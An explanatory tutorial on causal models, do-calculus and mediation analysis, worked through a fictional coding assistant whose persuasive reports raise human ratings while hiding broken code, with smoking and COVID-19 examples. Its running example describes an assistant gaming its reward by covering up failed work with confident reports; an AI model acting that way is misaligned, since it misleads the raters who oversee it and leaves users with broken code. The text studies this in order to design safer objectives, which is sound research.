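# Causal models for separating an agent's effect on the world from its effect on its reward

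## Causal graphs, interventions and the do-calculus

A structural causal model is a mathematical description of how some variables produce others. It lets researchers calculate the effect of changing one variable while leaving the rest of the system alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the theory, and researchers in healthcare, economics and the social sciences use it to estimate the effects of treatments and policies. AI safety researchers apply it to agents, which are systems that developers train to choose actions that earn a higher score, called the reward.

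The reward often comes from a person. Suppose a coding assistant attempts a programming task and submits its code with a written report. A person reads both and gives a rating, and the developer trains the assistant towards higher ratings. Working code tends to earn a high rating, but so does a report that sounds so thorough and confident that the person never looks for the bug. The developer receives the same number in both cases, so training may improve the assistant's reports while leaving its code unchanged or even making it worse. Separating the code's effect on the rating from the report's effect first requires a precise definition of what it means for the report to affect the rating.

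### A model of the rated assistant

The example has four variables. All its numbers are fictional.

- D is the difficulty of the task, easy or hard. Half the tasks are of each kind.
- A is the report: A = 0 for a plain one, A = 1 for a persuasive one.
- W is 1 if the code works and 0 if it does not.
- R is the rating.

Five arrows connect the four variables. Difficulty affects the report (D → A), because this assistant turns to persuasion mostly when the task is hard, and it affects whether the code works (D → W). The report affects the rating (A → R), and so does the code (W → R). Less obviously, a persuasive report makes the code somewhat more likely to fail (A → W), because it takes effort the assistant would otherwise put into testing. These arrows form the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles.

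A causal graph leaves out how strong the influences are. A structural causal model (SCM) adds that. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines one by four ingredients: background variables that come from outside the model, the variables inside it, a function that computes each inside variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables. In the version that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use, every inside variable has a background variable of its own, here called its noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. For the assistant the functions are:

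```
D = hard if N_D < 0.5, otherwise easy
A = 1 if N_A < 0.2 (easy task) or N_A < 0.8 (hard task), otherwise 0
W = 1 if N_W < p(D, A), otherwise 0
R = m(A, W) + N_R
```

The first three noise terms are random numbers between 0 and 1, and N_R is random variation in the rater's judgment, with mean zero. These four terms are the only source of randomness in the model. Once their values are fixed, the functions determine every other variable.

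The mean rating m(A, W) for a plain report is 2 if the code is broken and 8 if it works. For a persuasive report, it is 7 if the code is broken and 9 if it works. Persuasion therefore raises the mean rating by five points when the code is broken but by only one when it works. The table gives the probability p(D, A) that the code works and the resulting mean rating. For example, the mean for an easy task with a plain report is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8.

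| Task | Report | How often the assistant writes it on such tasks | Chance that the code works | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Plain | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| Easy | Persuasive | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8.4 |
| Hard | Plain | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Hard | Persuasive | 0.8 | 0.3 | 7.6 |

### What the graph implies about the data

Even without the numbers, the graph has consequences that a developer can look for in the data. D-separation identifies them by testing whether one variable can carry information about another when the values of certain other variables are known. To apply the test, the developer follows each path between the two variables, along the arrows or against them, and checks whether the known variables block it.

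There are three cases. In a chain such as D → W → R, knowing the middle variable blocks the path, so once W is known, difficulty gives no further information about R by that route. In a fork such as A ← D → W, knowing the common cause D also blocks the path. A collider, where two arrows meet as in D → W ← A, blocks the path until one learns the value of W or of something W affects, which opens it. Suppose the developer chose the report style by tossing a coin, so that style and difficulty were independent. They would still be related among the tasks where the code failed. Hard tasks would make up 75 per cent of the failures with a plain report and 70 per cent of those with a persuasive one.

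A set of known variables d-separates two other variables when it blocks every path between them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) restates two results about d-separation. If a set d-separates two variables, they are independent given that set, whatever probabilities one puts into the model. If it does not, at least some choice of probabilities makes them dependent given that set.

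In the assistant's graph, A and W together d-separate D from R. Conditioning on W blocks the path D → W → R, and conditioning on A blocks D → A → R. Conditioning on W also opens the collider path D → W ← A → R, but conditioning on A blocks it. So among plain reports on working code, easy and hard tasks should receive the same mean rating, and likewise for the other three combinations of A and W. A developer can check this, and if raters were more lenient on hard tasks, the graph would need another arrow from D to R.

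### Seeing a report and setting one

Suppose now that the developer has a large log of past tasks but no access to the functions behind it, and wants to know what a persuasive report does to the rating. The obvious step is to compare averages. Because the assistant saves persuasion for difficult work, 80 per cent of the persuasive reports come from hard tasks, against 20 per cent of the plain ones. The averages in the log are then:

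```
persuasive:  0.2 × 8.4 + 0.8 × 7.6 = 7.76
plain:       0.8 × 6.8 + 0.2 × 4.4 = 6.32
```

The gap in the log is 1.44 points, but it compares persuasive reports on mostly hard tasks with plain reports on mostly easy ones, and hard tasks get lower ratings with either kind of report. Difficulty is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome, so the gap includes the effect of difficulty as well as that of the report. Difficulty also distorts the figures for the code, which works in 72 per cent of the logged cases with a plain report and 38 per cent of those with a persuasive one. This makes the persuasive report look far more damaging than it is.

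Confounding can also reverse a ranking. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic whose physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of their patients and another to everyone else. In the paper's model, the oldest fifth do not recover on either treatment, so the clinic's records contain no recoveries on the first. But the first treatment is better, since it would cure 40 per cent of all patients and the second would cure fewer.

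The developer wants to know the effect of setting the report, which Pearl's do-operator expresses. The intervention do(A = 1) replaces the function for A with the constant 1 and leaves the noise and the functions for D, W and R unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrow from D to A, since difficulty no longer affects which report the assistant writes. P(r | do(A = 1)) is the probability of a rating r in this altered model, whereas P(r | A = 1) is the probability of r among the logged tasks where the report was persuasive.

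Bareinboim and colleagues place the two expressions on different levels of what they call the Pearl causal hierarchy. The first level is seeing, and the second is doing. The third is imagining, which covers questions about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Dividing an effect into direct and indirect parts requires this third level.

The most reliable way to measure the effect of an intervention is to carry it out. If the developer tosses a coin for each task to decide the style of the report, the difference in average ratings between the two styles estimates the effect of style on ratings. Such experiments cost money, and some would be unethical, so it matters whether the effect could be estimated from the existing log instead.

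### The three rules

Pearl published a method for this in 1995, the do-calculus. It has three rules for rewriting expressions. The aim is to apply them until no "do" remains, because we can then get every quantity in the expression from a log. In the rules below, X, Y, Z and C are any four disjoint sets of variables, and X and C may be empty.

Rule 1 says when one may drop an observation:

```
P(y | do(x), z, c) = P(y | do(x), c)
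```

This holds if X and C d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.

Rule 2 says when an action may count as an observation:

```
P(y | do(x), do(z), c) = P(y | do(x), z, c)
```

This holds if X and C d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z.

Rule 3 says when one may drop an action:

```
P(y | do(x), do(z), c) = P(y | do(x), c)
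```

This holds if X and C d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows into certain members of Z, namely those that are not ancestors of any member of C once the arrows into X are gone. (An ancestor of a variable is anything from which one can reach it by following the arrows.)

In these conditions, removing the arrows into X reproduces the intervention on X. In rule 2, removing the arrows out of Z removes Z's effects, so any path still open between Z and Y must run through a common cause. If no such path is open, observing a value of Z and setting Z to that value are equally informative about Y. Rule 3 keeps the arrows out of Z and tests whether setting Z could affect Y.

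The earlier finding about difficulty is an instance of rule 1. Once the developer has set the report and observed whether the code works, D adds no information about the rating, so P(r | do(a), w, d) = P(r | do(a), w). Rule 1 isn't strictly necessary, because Huang and Valtorta show in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012, first published in 2006) that applying rule 2 and then rule 3 gives the same result.

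### The effect of the report, from the log alone

The developer wants P(r | do(a)). Ordinary probability theory lets one split it by difficulty, and the rules do the rest:

```
P(r | do(a)) = Σ_d P(r | do(a), d) P(d | do(a))
             = Σ_d P(r | do(a), d) P(d)            (rule 3)
             = Σ_d P(r | a, d) P(d)                (rule 2)
```

The second line requires D and A to be d-separated in the graph without the arrow into A. The paths between them are D → W ← A and D → W → R ← A, and both are blocked because each contains a collider that is not conditioned on. This means that choosing a report does not change how hard the task was. The third line requires A and R to be d-separated given D in the graph without the arrows out of A. The only path between them is A ← D → W → R, and conditioning on D blocks it.

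The last expression has no "do" in it. It tells the developer to compare the two kinds of report within each level of difficulty and then to average over the difficulties in the proportions in which tasks actually arrive, half and half:

```
persuasive:  0.5 × 8.4 + 0.5 × 7.6 = 8.0
plain:       0.5 × 6.8 + 0.5 × 4.4 = 5.6
```

The effect of a persuasive report is therefore 2.4 points, compared with 1.44 in the raw comparison. It is 1.6 on easy tasks and 3.2 on hard ones, because hard tasks leave more broken code for a persuasive report to cover up. The same adjustment with W in place of R shows that the code would work 60 per cent of the time if all reports were plain and 50 per cent if all were persuasive. Persuasive reporting thus lowers the share of working code by ten percentage points, compared with a difference of thirty-four in the raw log.

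This calculation depends on two conditions. The first, called positivity, is that the log contains both kinds of report at both levels of difficulty. If the assistant always wrote persuasive reports on hard tasks, the figure of 4.4 would be missing and no formula could supply it. The second is that nothing outside the graph influences both the report and the rating. This condition would fail if the assistant recognised lenient raters and wrote persuasive reports especially for them, because a path from A to R through the rater's leniency would stay open after adjusting for D. Researchers usually draw such a hidden common cause as a dashed arrow with two heads.

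The developer can also use the separate effects for easy and hard tasks to estimate the effect in other circumstances. Pearl discusses applying the results of a trial in Los Angeles to New York, where the population is older. If age is the only relevant difference, the effect in New York is the average of the effects at each age in Los Angeles, weighted by New York's age distribution. In the assistant's case, a customer with three hard tasks for every easy one would see an effect of 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 3.2 = 2.8 points.

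### When an effect is identifiable

An effect is identifiable if one can compute it from a stated kind of data, given the assumptions in the graph. Formally, any two SCMs that satisfy these assumptions and produce the same data must also give the same value for the effect. If two such SCMs give different values, no amount of data of that kind can determine the effect.

Whether the effect of the report is identifiable depends on what the developer recorded. Suppose the log has no column for difficulty. The model above fits this log and gives an effect of 2.4, but a rival model generates identical records of A, W and R. In the rival model, difficulty makes no difference to the code, which works 72 per cent of the time after a plain report and 38 per cent after a persuasive one. The graph allows this because an arrow stands for a possible influence, which may be nil. Nothing confounds the comparison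 in this model, and the effect is 1.44. The effect is therefore not identifiable from a log without difficulty. Huang and Valtorta note that all causal effects can be computed when the log covers every variable in the graph.

Whether an effect is identifiable depends on the graph, and the graph cannot be determined from data alone. If the arrow between D and A is reversed, so that the report influences the difficulty, the new graph implies exactly the same independences as the old one, so the log cannot be used to tell them apart. But in the new graph the raw gap of 1.44 is the correct effect, and adjusting for D is a mistake. The developer rejects the new graph because a task is easy or hard before anyone writes a report about it, a fact that does not come from the log.

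Pearl proved in 1995 that the three rules never lead from a true statement to a false one, and he conjectured that they are also complete, meaning that they can reach every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta proved the conjecture in 2006, as did Shpitser and Pearl independently in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*. If an effect is identifiable from observational data on the observed variables, some sequence of the rules will remove every "do", so if no sequence does, the effect is not identifiable from those data.

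Tikka and Karvanen (2018) point out in *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* that the rules of do-calculus do not directly indicate whether a causal effect is identifiable. Someone who fails to derive a formula with them therefore cannot tell whether none exists or they have not found it yet. Settling this requires an algorithm, and Shpitser and Pearl supplied one along with their proof. It returns a formula whenever one exists.

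*On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) confirms that the rules are complete for the classic problem and several extensions of it, but shows that they are incomplete when the data are an arbitrary collection of partial tables. In its counterexample, two variables, A and B, share a hidden common cause. A has one effect, C, and B has one effect, D. The data are three separate tables, which cover A and B, A and D, and B and C. These tables determine how C and D vary together, but no sequence of the rules and ordinary probability steps leads to the answer. Finding it requires solving a set of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions, all giving the same final value. Derivations by the rules use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the paper proves that no single formula built from these operations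 works for all models with this graph. This limit might affect a developer who combines partial records from several sources, but it doesn't affect one who has a single complete log.

### Adding an agent to the graph

So far, A has had a function that described the assistant's existing habits. Training changes those habits, so to study its effects we have to leave that function unspecified. Influence diagrams, which are graphs for modelling decisions, do this. Everitt and colleagues trace them to work by Howard and Matheson in 1984. Analysts have traditionally used them to help people make better decisions. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues instead use them to predict how a machine-learning system will behave if training makes it good at its objective, including which variables it has reason to influence.

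A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph in which some nodes are marked as an agent's decisions and others as the utility it maximises. Each utility node holds a number, and if there are several, the agent maximises their expected sum. A decision node has no function until someone supplies one. The arrows into it show what information the agent has when it chooses. In one example from the 2019 paper, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat. The right number depends on how active the person is, but the system has only a step count, so the arrow into the decision comes from the step count and not from the activity.

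In the assistant's diagram, A is the decision, R is the utility, and D and W remain ordinary variables. The arrow from D to A now means that the assistant can tell whether the task is easy or hard before it writes the report. A policy is a rule for choosing the report based on that information. Given a policy, A has a function again and the diagram is again an SCM, so interventions, d-separation and the three rules apply as before.

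Different policies give different SCMs, which can be compared. The policy recorded in the log has a mean rating of 7.04 and produces working code on 55 per cent of tasks. An assistant that used persuasion equally often but ignored difficulty would average 6.8, because it would use some of its persuasion on easy tasks, where persuasion raises the rating less. Bareinboim and colleagues warn more generally that copying how often somebody takes each action can give worse results than theirs if they acted on information that the copier lacks. Writing a persuasive report every time maximises the mean rating, at 8.0, but lowers the share of working code to 50 per cent. Writing a plain report every time would produce the most working code of any policy, 60 per cent, and the lowest mean rating, 5.6.

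## A rated assistant: dividing one effect between two paths

A persuasive report raises the coding assistant's mean rating by 2.4 points. This is the report's total effect, the mean rating under do(A = 1) minus the mean rating under do(A = 0). The report affects the rating both directly (A → R) and through the code (A → W → R). The developer wants to know how much of the total effect comes from each path, because the customer will use the code and not the report.

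"Direct" means only that the graph names no variable in between. A persuasive report presumably works through the rater's trust or attention, and the arrow A → R stands for all of that. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021) compares countries using a graph with a similar direct arrow. In that graph, a country affects the share of confirmed patients who die partly through the patients' ages and partly through the direct arrow, which covers hospital beds, air pollution, public policy and everything else the graph leaves out.

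### Holding the code fixed

The simplest way to isolate the direct route is to hold the code fixed and change only the report. The result is the controlled direct effect:

```
CDE(w) = E[R | do(A = 1, W = w)] − E[R | do(A = 0, W = w)]
```

In the model, this is 5 points when the code fails and 1 point when it works. The developer could measure both values by breaking or repairing the code and then choosing the report's style by coin toss.

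These two numbers are useful, but they don't divide the 2.4 points between the two paths. Each describes a world in which all code fails or all code works, whereas in the actual stream of tasks some code fails and some works. There is also no controlled effect for the route through the code. Holding W fixed blocks A → W → R, but the arrow A → R has no variable on it that the developer could hold fixed to block it. Because of this difficulty, indirect effects still seemed to have no operational meaning in 2000. Pearl (2013) gave them one in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001.

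### Natural effects

Pearl's approach lets the code vary from task to task, but gives it on each task the state it would have had under a reference action, here the plain report. For each task, W(0) is 1 if the code would work with a plain report, and W(1) is 1 if it would work with a persuasive one. R(0) and R(1) are the ratings the task would receive with the plain and persuasive reports, respectively. R(1, W(0)) is the rating the task would receive with a persuasive report if the code were in the state it would have had with a plain one.

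R(1, W(0)) is a nested counterfactual, since the answer to one hypothetical question (would the code have worked?) becomes an input to another. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who might put a lecture online. We can ask how students would do in the test if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online.

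The structural causal model gives these quantities definite values because every hypothetical about a task uses the same noise. On an easy task, the code works with a plain report if N_W is below 0.8, and with a persuasive report if N_W is below 0.7. So a task with N_W = 0.75 has code that works only if the report is plain. On hard tasks the two limits are 0.4 and 0.3. Averaging over easy and hard tasks gives three groups, shown here with their mean ratings:

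| Tasks on which the code | Share | R(0) | R(1) | R(1, W(0)) | R(0, W(1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| works with either report | 0.5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| works only with a plain report | 0.1 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| fails with either report | 0.4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| All tasks | 1.0 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 5.0 |

The natural direct effect changes the report while the code stays as it would be with a plain report. The natural indirect effect leaves the report plain while the code changes to what it would be with a persuasive one:

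```
natural direct effect   = E[R(1, W(0))] − E[R(0)] = 8.2 − 5.6 =  2.6
natural indirect effect = E[R(0, W(1))] − E[R(0)] = 5.0 − 5.6 = −0.6
```

Both effects answer practical questions. Pearl describes a drug that causes headaches, so patients on it take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The manufacturer is thinking of removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still work. The natural direct effect answers this, because it leaves each patient with the aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Fixing everyone's aspirin at one dose would not, because people also take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts. In the assistant's case, persuasive reports would add 2.6 points to ratings if a separate program wrote them, so that they took no effort away from testing. Ratings would fall by 0.6 points if the assistant neglected testing as much as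 it does when it writes persuasively, but the developer rewrote every report in a plain style before a rater saw it.

The two effects have opposite signs here, as is common in real data. Von Kügelgen and his co-authors compared China with Italy in early March 2020 and found that the share of confirmed COVID-19 patients who had died was 2.2 percentage points higher in Italy overall, but lower in Italy within every age group. The natural direct effect of changing country from China to Italy was therefore negative, while the indirect effect through age was more than 3 points, because Italy's patients were much older. The direct effect turned positive in mid-March, at about the time of reports that hospitals in northern Italy were close to collapse. Across all the countries in the study, the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs in 64 of 132 comparisons, so a total effect can reveal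 little about its parts. These estimates assume no hidden common causes, and differences in who got tested may distort them.

### The mediation formula

The table above relied on knowing the model's functions. A developer who has only the log can get the same mean from Pearl's mediation formula, provided the noise terms are independent:

```
E[R(1, W(0))] = Σ_w E[R | A = 1, w] P(w | do(A = 0))
              = 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2
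```

One takes the mean ratings of persuasive reports on working and on broken code, and weights them by how often code works when reports are plain. The derivation has three steps:

```
E[R(1, W(0))] = Σ_w E[R(1, w) | W(0) = w] P(W(0) = w)
              = Σ_w E[R(1, w)] P(W(0) = w)
              = Σ_w E[R | A = 1, w] P(w | do(A = 0))
```

The first line sorts tasks by whether their code would work with a plain report. This replaces the nested counterfactual with simpler ones, and *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) proves that this can always be done.

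The second line drops the condition W(0) = w, which relies on the noise terms being independent. Once the report and the state of the code are set, the rating varies only with the rater's noise, N_R. Whether the code would have worked with a plain report depends on the difficulty and on N_W, both of which are independent of N_R. This step would be invalid if vague instructions made code fail and also made raters easier to impress.

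The third line replaces the hypothetical quantities with ones that the developer can estimate. W(0) has the same distribution as W under do(A = 0), which the developer obtains by adjusting for difficulty. Because A and W are the only direct causes of R, the rating has the same distribution whether their values are observed or set.

Subtracting E[R(0)] shows that the natural direct effect is an average of the two controlled effects, weighted by how often code fails and works with plain reports: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. The corresponding formula for the natural indirect effect is:

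```
Σ_w E[R | A = 0, w] [P(w | do(A = 1)) − P(w | do(A = 0))]
```

With a plain report, working code earns six points more than broken code. Persuasion lowers the share of working code from 0.6 to 0.5, so the result is 6 × (−0.1) = −0.6. Using the raw shares from the log, unadjusted for difficulty, would give −2.04.

### Why the parts do not add up

The natural direct and indirect effects sum to 2.6 − 0.6 = 2.0, which is 0.4 less than the total effect of 2.4. The difference comes entirely from the tenth of tasks on which the code works only with a plain report.

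On such a task, changing the report from plain to persuasive lowers the rating from 8 to 7, a total effect of −1. The direct effect is +1, because a persuasive report on code that still works would earn 9. The indirect effect is −6, because a plain report on broken code would earn 2. These add up to −5, which differs from the total effect by 4 points. The difference arises because persuasion both breaks the code and hides the fact. Broken code lowers the rating by six points when the report is plain but by only two when it is persuasive. Such tasks are a tenth of the total, so the difference averages 0.4 points over all tasks.

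This is an interaction: the effect of the code on the rating depends on the report. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, treats it as a part in its own right, which he calls the mediated interactive effect. The formula for it in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* uses the same four averages as the bottom row of the table:

```
E[R(1)] − E[R(0, W(1))] − E[R(1, W(0))] + E[R(0)]
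  = 8.0 − 5.0 − 8.2 + 5.6 = 0.4
```

An interaction can even account for an entire effect. Von Kügelgen and his co-authors repeat an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Patients who take the drug recover, but its direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the activated protein, and its indirect effect is also zero because the activated protein does nothing without the drug.

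The parts do add up in linear models, where a given change in one cause always adds the same amount to the outcome. This would be the case if a persuasive report raised the rating by three points whether or not the code worked. But raters are unlikely to behave this way, because there is more for a persuasive report to hide when the code is broken. An analysis that assumed a linear model would leave out this difference, which is one of the developer's main worries.

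### The choice of reference action

Researchers who want two parts that sum exactly to the total have to assign the 0.4 to one of the routes. One convention assigns it to the route through the code, by measuring that route with the persuasive report held fixed:

```
E[R(1)] − E[R(1, W(0))] = 8.0 − 8.2 = −0.2
```

The direct effect of 2.6 and the effect through the code of −0.2 then add up to the total effect, 2.4. We can also keep −0.6 for the code and measure the direct effect with the code as a persuasive report would leave it. The direct effect is then 8.0 − 5.0 = 3.0, and the total is again 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4. Pearl's theorem expresses the first sum as a subtraction. The total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change, from persuasive back to plain reports, gains 0.2 points through the code, so the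 total is 2.6 − 0.2 = 2.4.

Papers name these effects inconsistently, so comparing published figures requires checking the formulas. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) uses "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that equals −0.2 here, whereas Pearl uses it for the one that equals −0.6. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) distinguishes a "total" indirect effect, measured with the new action in place, from a "pure" one, measured at the reference. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) treats "pure" and "natural" as synonyms when discussing the direct effect.

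The choice of which report to hold fixed can also change the sign of the effect through the code. Suppose raters gave a failed job with a persuasive report 9.5 points instead of 7, perhaps because a moving account of obstacles impressed them more than a smooth success. The mean rating under persuasive reports would be 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9.5 = 9.25. If the reports stayed persuasive but the code were as it would be under plain reports, the mean would be 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9.5 = 9.2. The effect through the code would therefore be +0.05 with the persuasive report held fixed, but still −0.6 with the plain report held fixed, since no rating of a plain report has changed.

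Both figures are valid. The first is the effect of neglected testing on ratings when raters read persuasive reports, and the second is its effect when they read plain ones. More data could make both figures more precise but would not show which one to use. For a developer who wants to reward working code, the plain report is the better reference, because raters who read plain reports rate working code much higher than broken code. Choosing a reference requires judging when to trust the raters, and the developer has to do this before calculating anything.

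### What do-expressions cannot state

Each expression in the do-calculus describes one altered model, in which some variables are fixed and the others respond. R(1, W(0)) doesn't fit this form because the report has to be plain to determine whether the code works and persuasive to determine the rating, and no task can have both reports. The intervention do(A = 1, W = w) doesn't express it either, because it sets the code to the same state on every task, while W(0) differs between tasks.

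Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with observing in 1992 that measuring a natural effect would require testing the same people both with and without the treatment, which is rarely possible. The same problem arises if a developer tries to run each of the assistant's tasks twice. The developer could perhaps rerun the assistant with identical random numbers, but could not return a human rater to their state before reading the first report.

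The mediation formula has a do-expression on its right-hand side, but it equals the natural effect only because of the assumption about noise. The two differ in a rival model that drops this assumption. In that model, on tasks where the code works only with a plain report, a persuasive report on working code would earn 7 instead of 9. On tasks where the code fails with either report, a persuasive report on working code would earn somewhat more than 9, so that the averages for easy tasks and for hard tasks both stay at 9.

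The average ratings from experiments on the report and the code would not reveal this change. When the assistant writes persuasive reports in the ordinary way, the code on all the altered tasks is broken, so raters never see the combination whose rating has changed. If the developer repairs all the code first, the low and high ratings cancel out in the average. But the mean of R(1, W(0)) is now 0.5 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.0, and the natural direct effect is 2.4 instead of 2.6. Since the two models give the same average rating in every such experiment but different natural direct effects, no formula that uses only those averages can define the effect.

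Experiments alone cannot determine even the share of tasks in the table's middle group, where the code would work with one report and fail with the other. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) notes that finding joint probabilities of this kind requires extra assumptions. For the assistant, it would be enough to assume that persuasion never makes broken code work. The share is then 60 per cent minus 50 per cent, or 10 per cent.

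Some researchers avoid natural effects for this reason. Naimi (2014) points out that they depend on "cross-world" assumptions, which connect what would happen under one action with what would happen under another, and suggests that controlled direct effects may serve public health better. This objection is strong when a controlled effect answers the question. For example, a developer deciding whether to have someone test every submission before rating it can learn a lot from knowing that persuasion adds five points to the rating of broken code and one point to the rating of working code. But there is no controlled effect for the route through the code, so a developer who wants to credit the assistant for that route alone needs the natural effect and its assumptions.

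Pearl argues in defence that some real policies switch off a path without fixing a variable. For example, removing the headaches that a drug causes is different from removing all headaches, since patients also get them for other reasons. He accepts that a more detailed model could represent such a policy as an ordinary intervention. In the assistant's case, one could use separate variables for the report that the assistant prepares while coding and the report that the rater reads. The developer could then set the first to plain and the second to persuasive. Pearl considers such models unnatural and prefers a definition that works with the original graph.

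### Effects along chosen arrows

That definition also covers effects that are not purely direct or purely indirect. A path-specific effect is the effect an action has through chosen arrows only. Pearl constructs it as follows in Definition 8.

1. Choose the action to study, a reference action, and the set of arrows along which influence may pass.
2. For each variable, separate the direct causes whose arrows into it are in the chosen set from those whose arrows are not.
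3. Work out the value that every variable would have under the reference action, with the noise as it is.
4. Rewrite each variable's function. Causes with chosen arrows supply their current values, and all other causes supply the values from step 3.
5. In this modified model, change the action from the reference to the one under study. The resulting change in the outcome is the path-specific effect.

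To find the assistant's effect through the code, choose the arrows A → W and W → R, with the plain report as the reference. The function for W stays as it was, and the function for R changes from m(A, W) + N_R to:

```
R = m(0, W) + N_R
```

The report still affects the code, but the rating is now determined as though every report were plain. (The arrow D → W is also outside the chosen set, but this makes no difference because the choice of report does not affect the difficulty.) Changing A from 0 to 1 in the modified model lowers the mean rating from 5.6 to 5.0, so the path-specific effect, which here is the natural indirect effect, is −0.6.

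Choosing only A → R gives the natural direct effect. The rating becomes m(A, W(0)) + N_R, and changing the report raises the mean rating from 5.6 to 8.2. Choosing every arrow leaves the model unchanged and gives the total effect of 2.4.

The definition is more useful when the graph has more paths. Suppose the assistant spends less time testing when it writes a persuasive report, less testing makes the code more likely to fail, and raters can see the testing time and give credit for it regardless of the code. Testing time, T, then has arrows to both W and R. A developer who wants only the effect that runs A → T → W → R keeps those three arrows. In the modified model, W depends on the testing time under the actual report, while R depends directly on the testing time there would have been under a plain one.

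Holding T or W constant could not isolate this effect, because the influence is transmitted only if both change. Pearl's illustration likewise has a variable that passes its current value along one arrow and its reference value along another. He notes that such an effect may be impossible to learn from data even if every noise term is independent. The definition still gives it an exact value in any fully specified model.

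### What an agent would choose

The same definition can be used to score an agent's decisions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) bases a training method on it, using a default action as the reference. In the assistant's case, the developer would replace the rating with the part of the action's effect that travels through the code.

An assistant that maximises the mean rating always writes persuasive reports. If it instead maximises the effect through the code, measured from the plain report, a plain report scores 0 because it is the reference, and a persuasive one scores −0.6 on both easy and hard tasks. The assistant therefore always writes plain reports, the policy with the most working code and the lowest mean rating. The raters have not changed and still give persuasive reports higher ratings.

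The next table shows the choice under each objective, with the persuasive report's score first and the plain report's score second. The last column uses the altered ratings, in which a persuasive report on broken code earns 9.5.

| The assistant maximises | Original ratings | Altered ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | Persuasive (8.0 against 5.6) | Persuasive (9.25 against 5.6) |
| Effect through the code, measured from the plain report | Plain (−0.6 against 0) | Plain (−0.6 against 0) |
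| Effect through the code, measured from the persuasive report | Plain (0 against 0.2) | Persuasive (0 against −0.05) |

With the original ratings, the assistant writes plain reports under either reference. With the altered ratings and the persuasive reference, the objective gives broken code a higher value than working code, because it scores the code as raters would if they had read a persuasive report. The assistant then writes persuasive reports because doing so damages the code, even though the developer has removed the report's direct influence on the rating from the objective.

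## Smoking and nicotine-free cigarettes: when experiments cannot separate the paths

The coding assistant's direct and indirect effects were easy to compute because the model specified every function and every noise term. Researchers who study people have only records and sometimes experiments, and even unlimited amounts of both are not enough to determine some effects.

*Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) examines the problem through an example based on one of Pearl's. A trial randomly assigns smokers to continue (A = 1) or stop (A = 0). The researchers record whether each person has high blood pressure after one month (W = 1) and whether they have had a heart attack after three months (R = 1). Smoking can cause heart attacks by raising blood pressure (A → W → R) or in other ways (A → R).

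Suppose a manufacturer makes cigarettes without nicotine. Suppose also that nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that nothing else in smoke affects blood pressure. People who smoked the new cigarettes would have the blood pressure of non-smokers but would still suffer the other damage from smoke. Their rate of heart attacks would be the mean of R(1, W(0)), and subtracting the rate among people who stopped smoking would give the natural direct effect. Can the trial of ordinary cigarettes predict the heart attack rate for nicotine-free cigarettes before anyone has smoked them?

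The mediation formula gives such a prediction. It averages the heart attack rates of smokers with normal and with high blood pressure, weighting each rate by how common that blood pressure level is among people who stopped smoking. But the formula relies on assumptions that random assignment does not guarantee.

### A hidden common cause of blood pressure and heart attacks

Suppose that half the people in the trial have an undiagnosed kidney disease, which makes both high blood pressure and heart attacks more likely. Suppose also that blood pressure itself has no effect on the heart, so the whole effect of smoking on heart attacks is direct.

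| Kidney disease | Smokes | Chance of high blood pressure | Chance of a heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | 10% |
| No | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 40% | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 40% |

Smoking raises the overall heart attack rate from 20 to 30 per cent, so the direct effect is 10 points. The mediation formula gives a different answer. Among smokers with normal blood pressure, 20 per cent have the disease, and the heart attack rate in this group is 24 per cent. Among smokers with high blood pressure, 80 per cent have it, and the rate is 36 per cent. Since 25 per cent of the people who stopped have high blood pressure, the formula predicts:

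```
0.75 × 24 + 0.25 × 36 = 27 per cent
```

This makes the direct effect 7 points and attributes the other 3 to blood pressure, which has no effect. Random assignment made the disease equally common among smokers and non-smokers, but it could not do the same for smokers with high and with normal blood pressure, the two groups that the formula compares.

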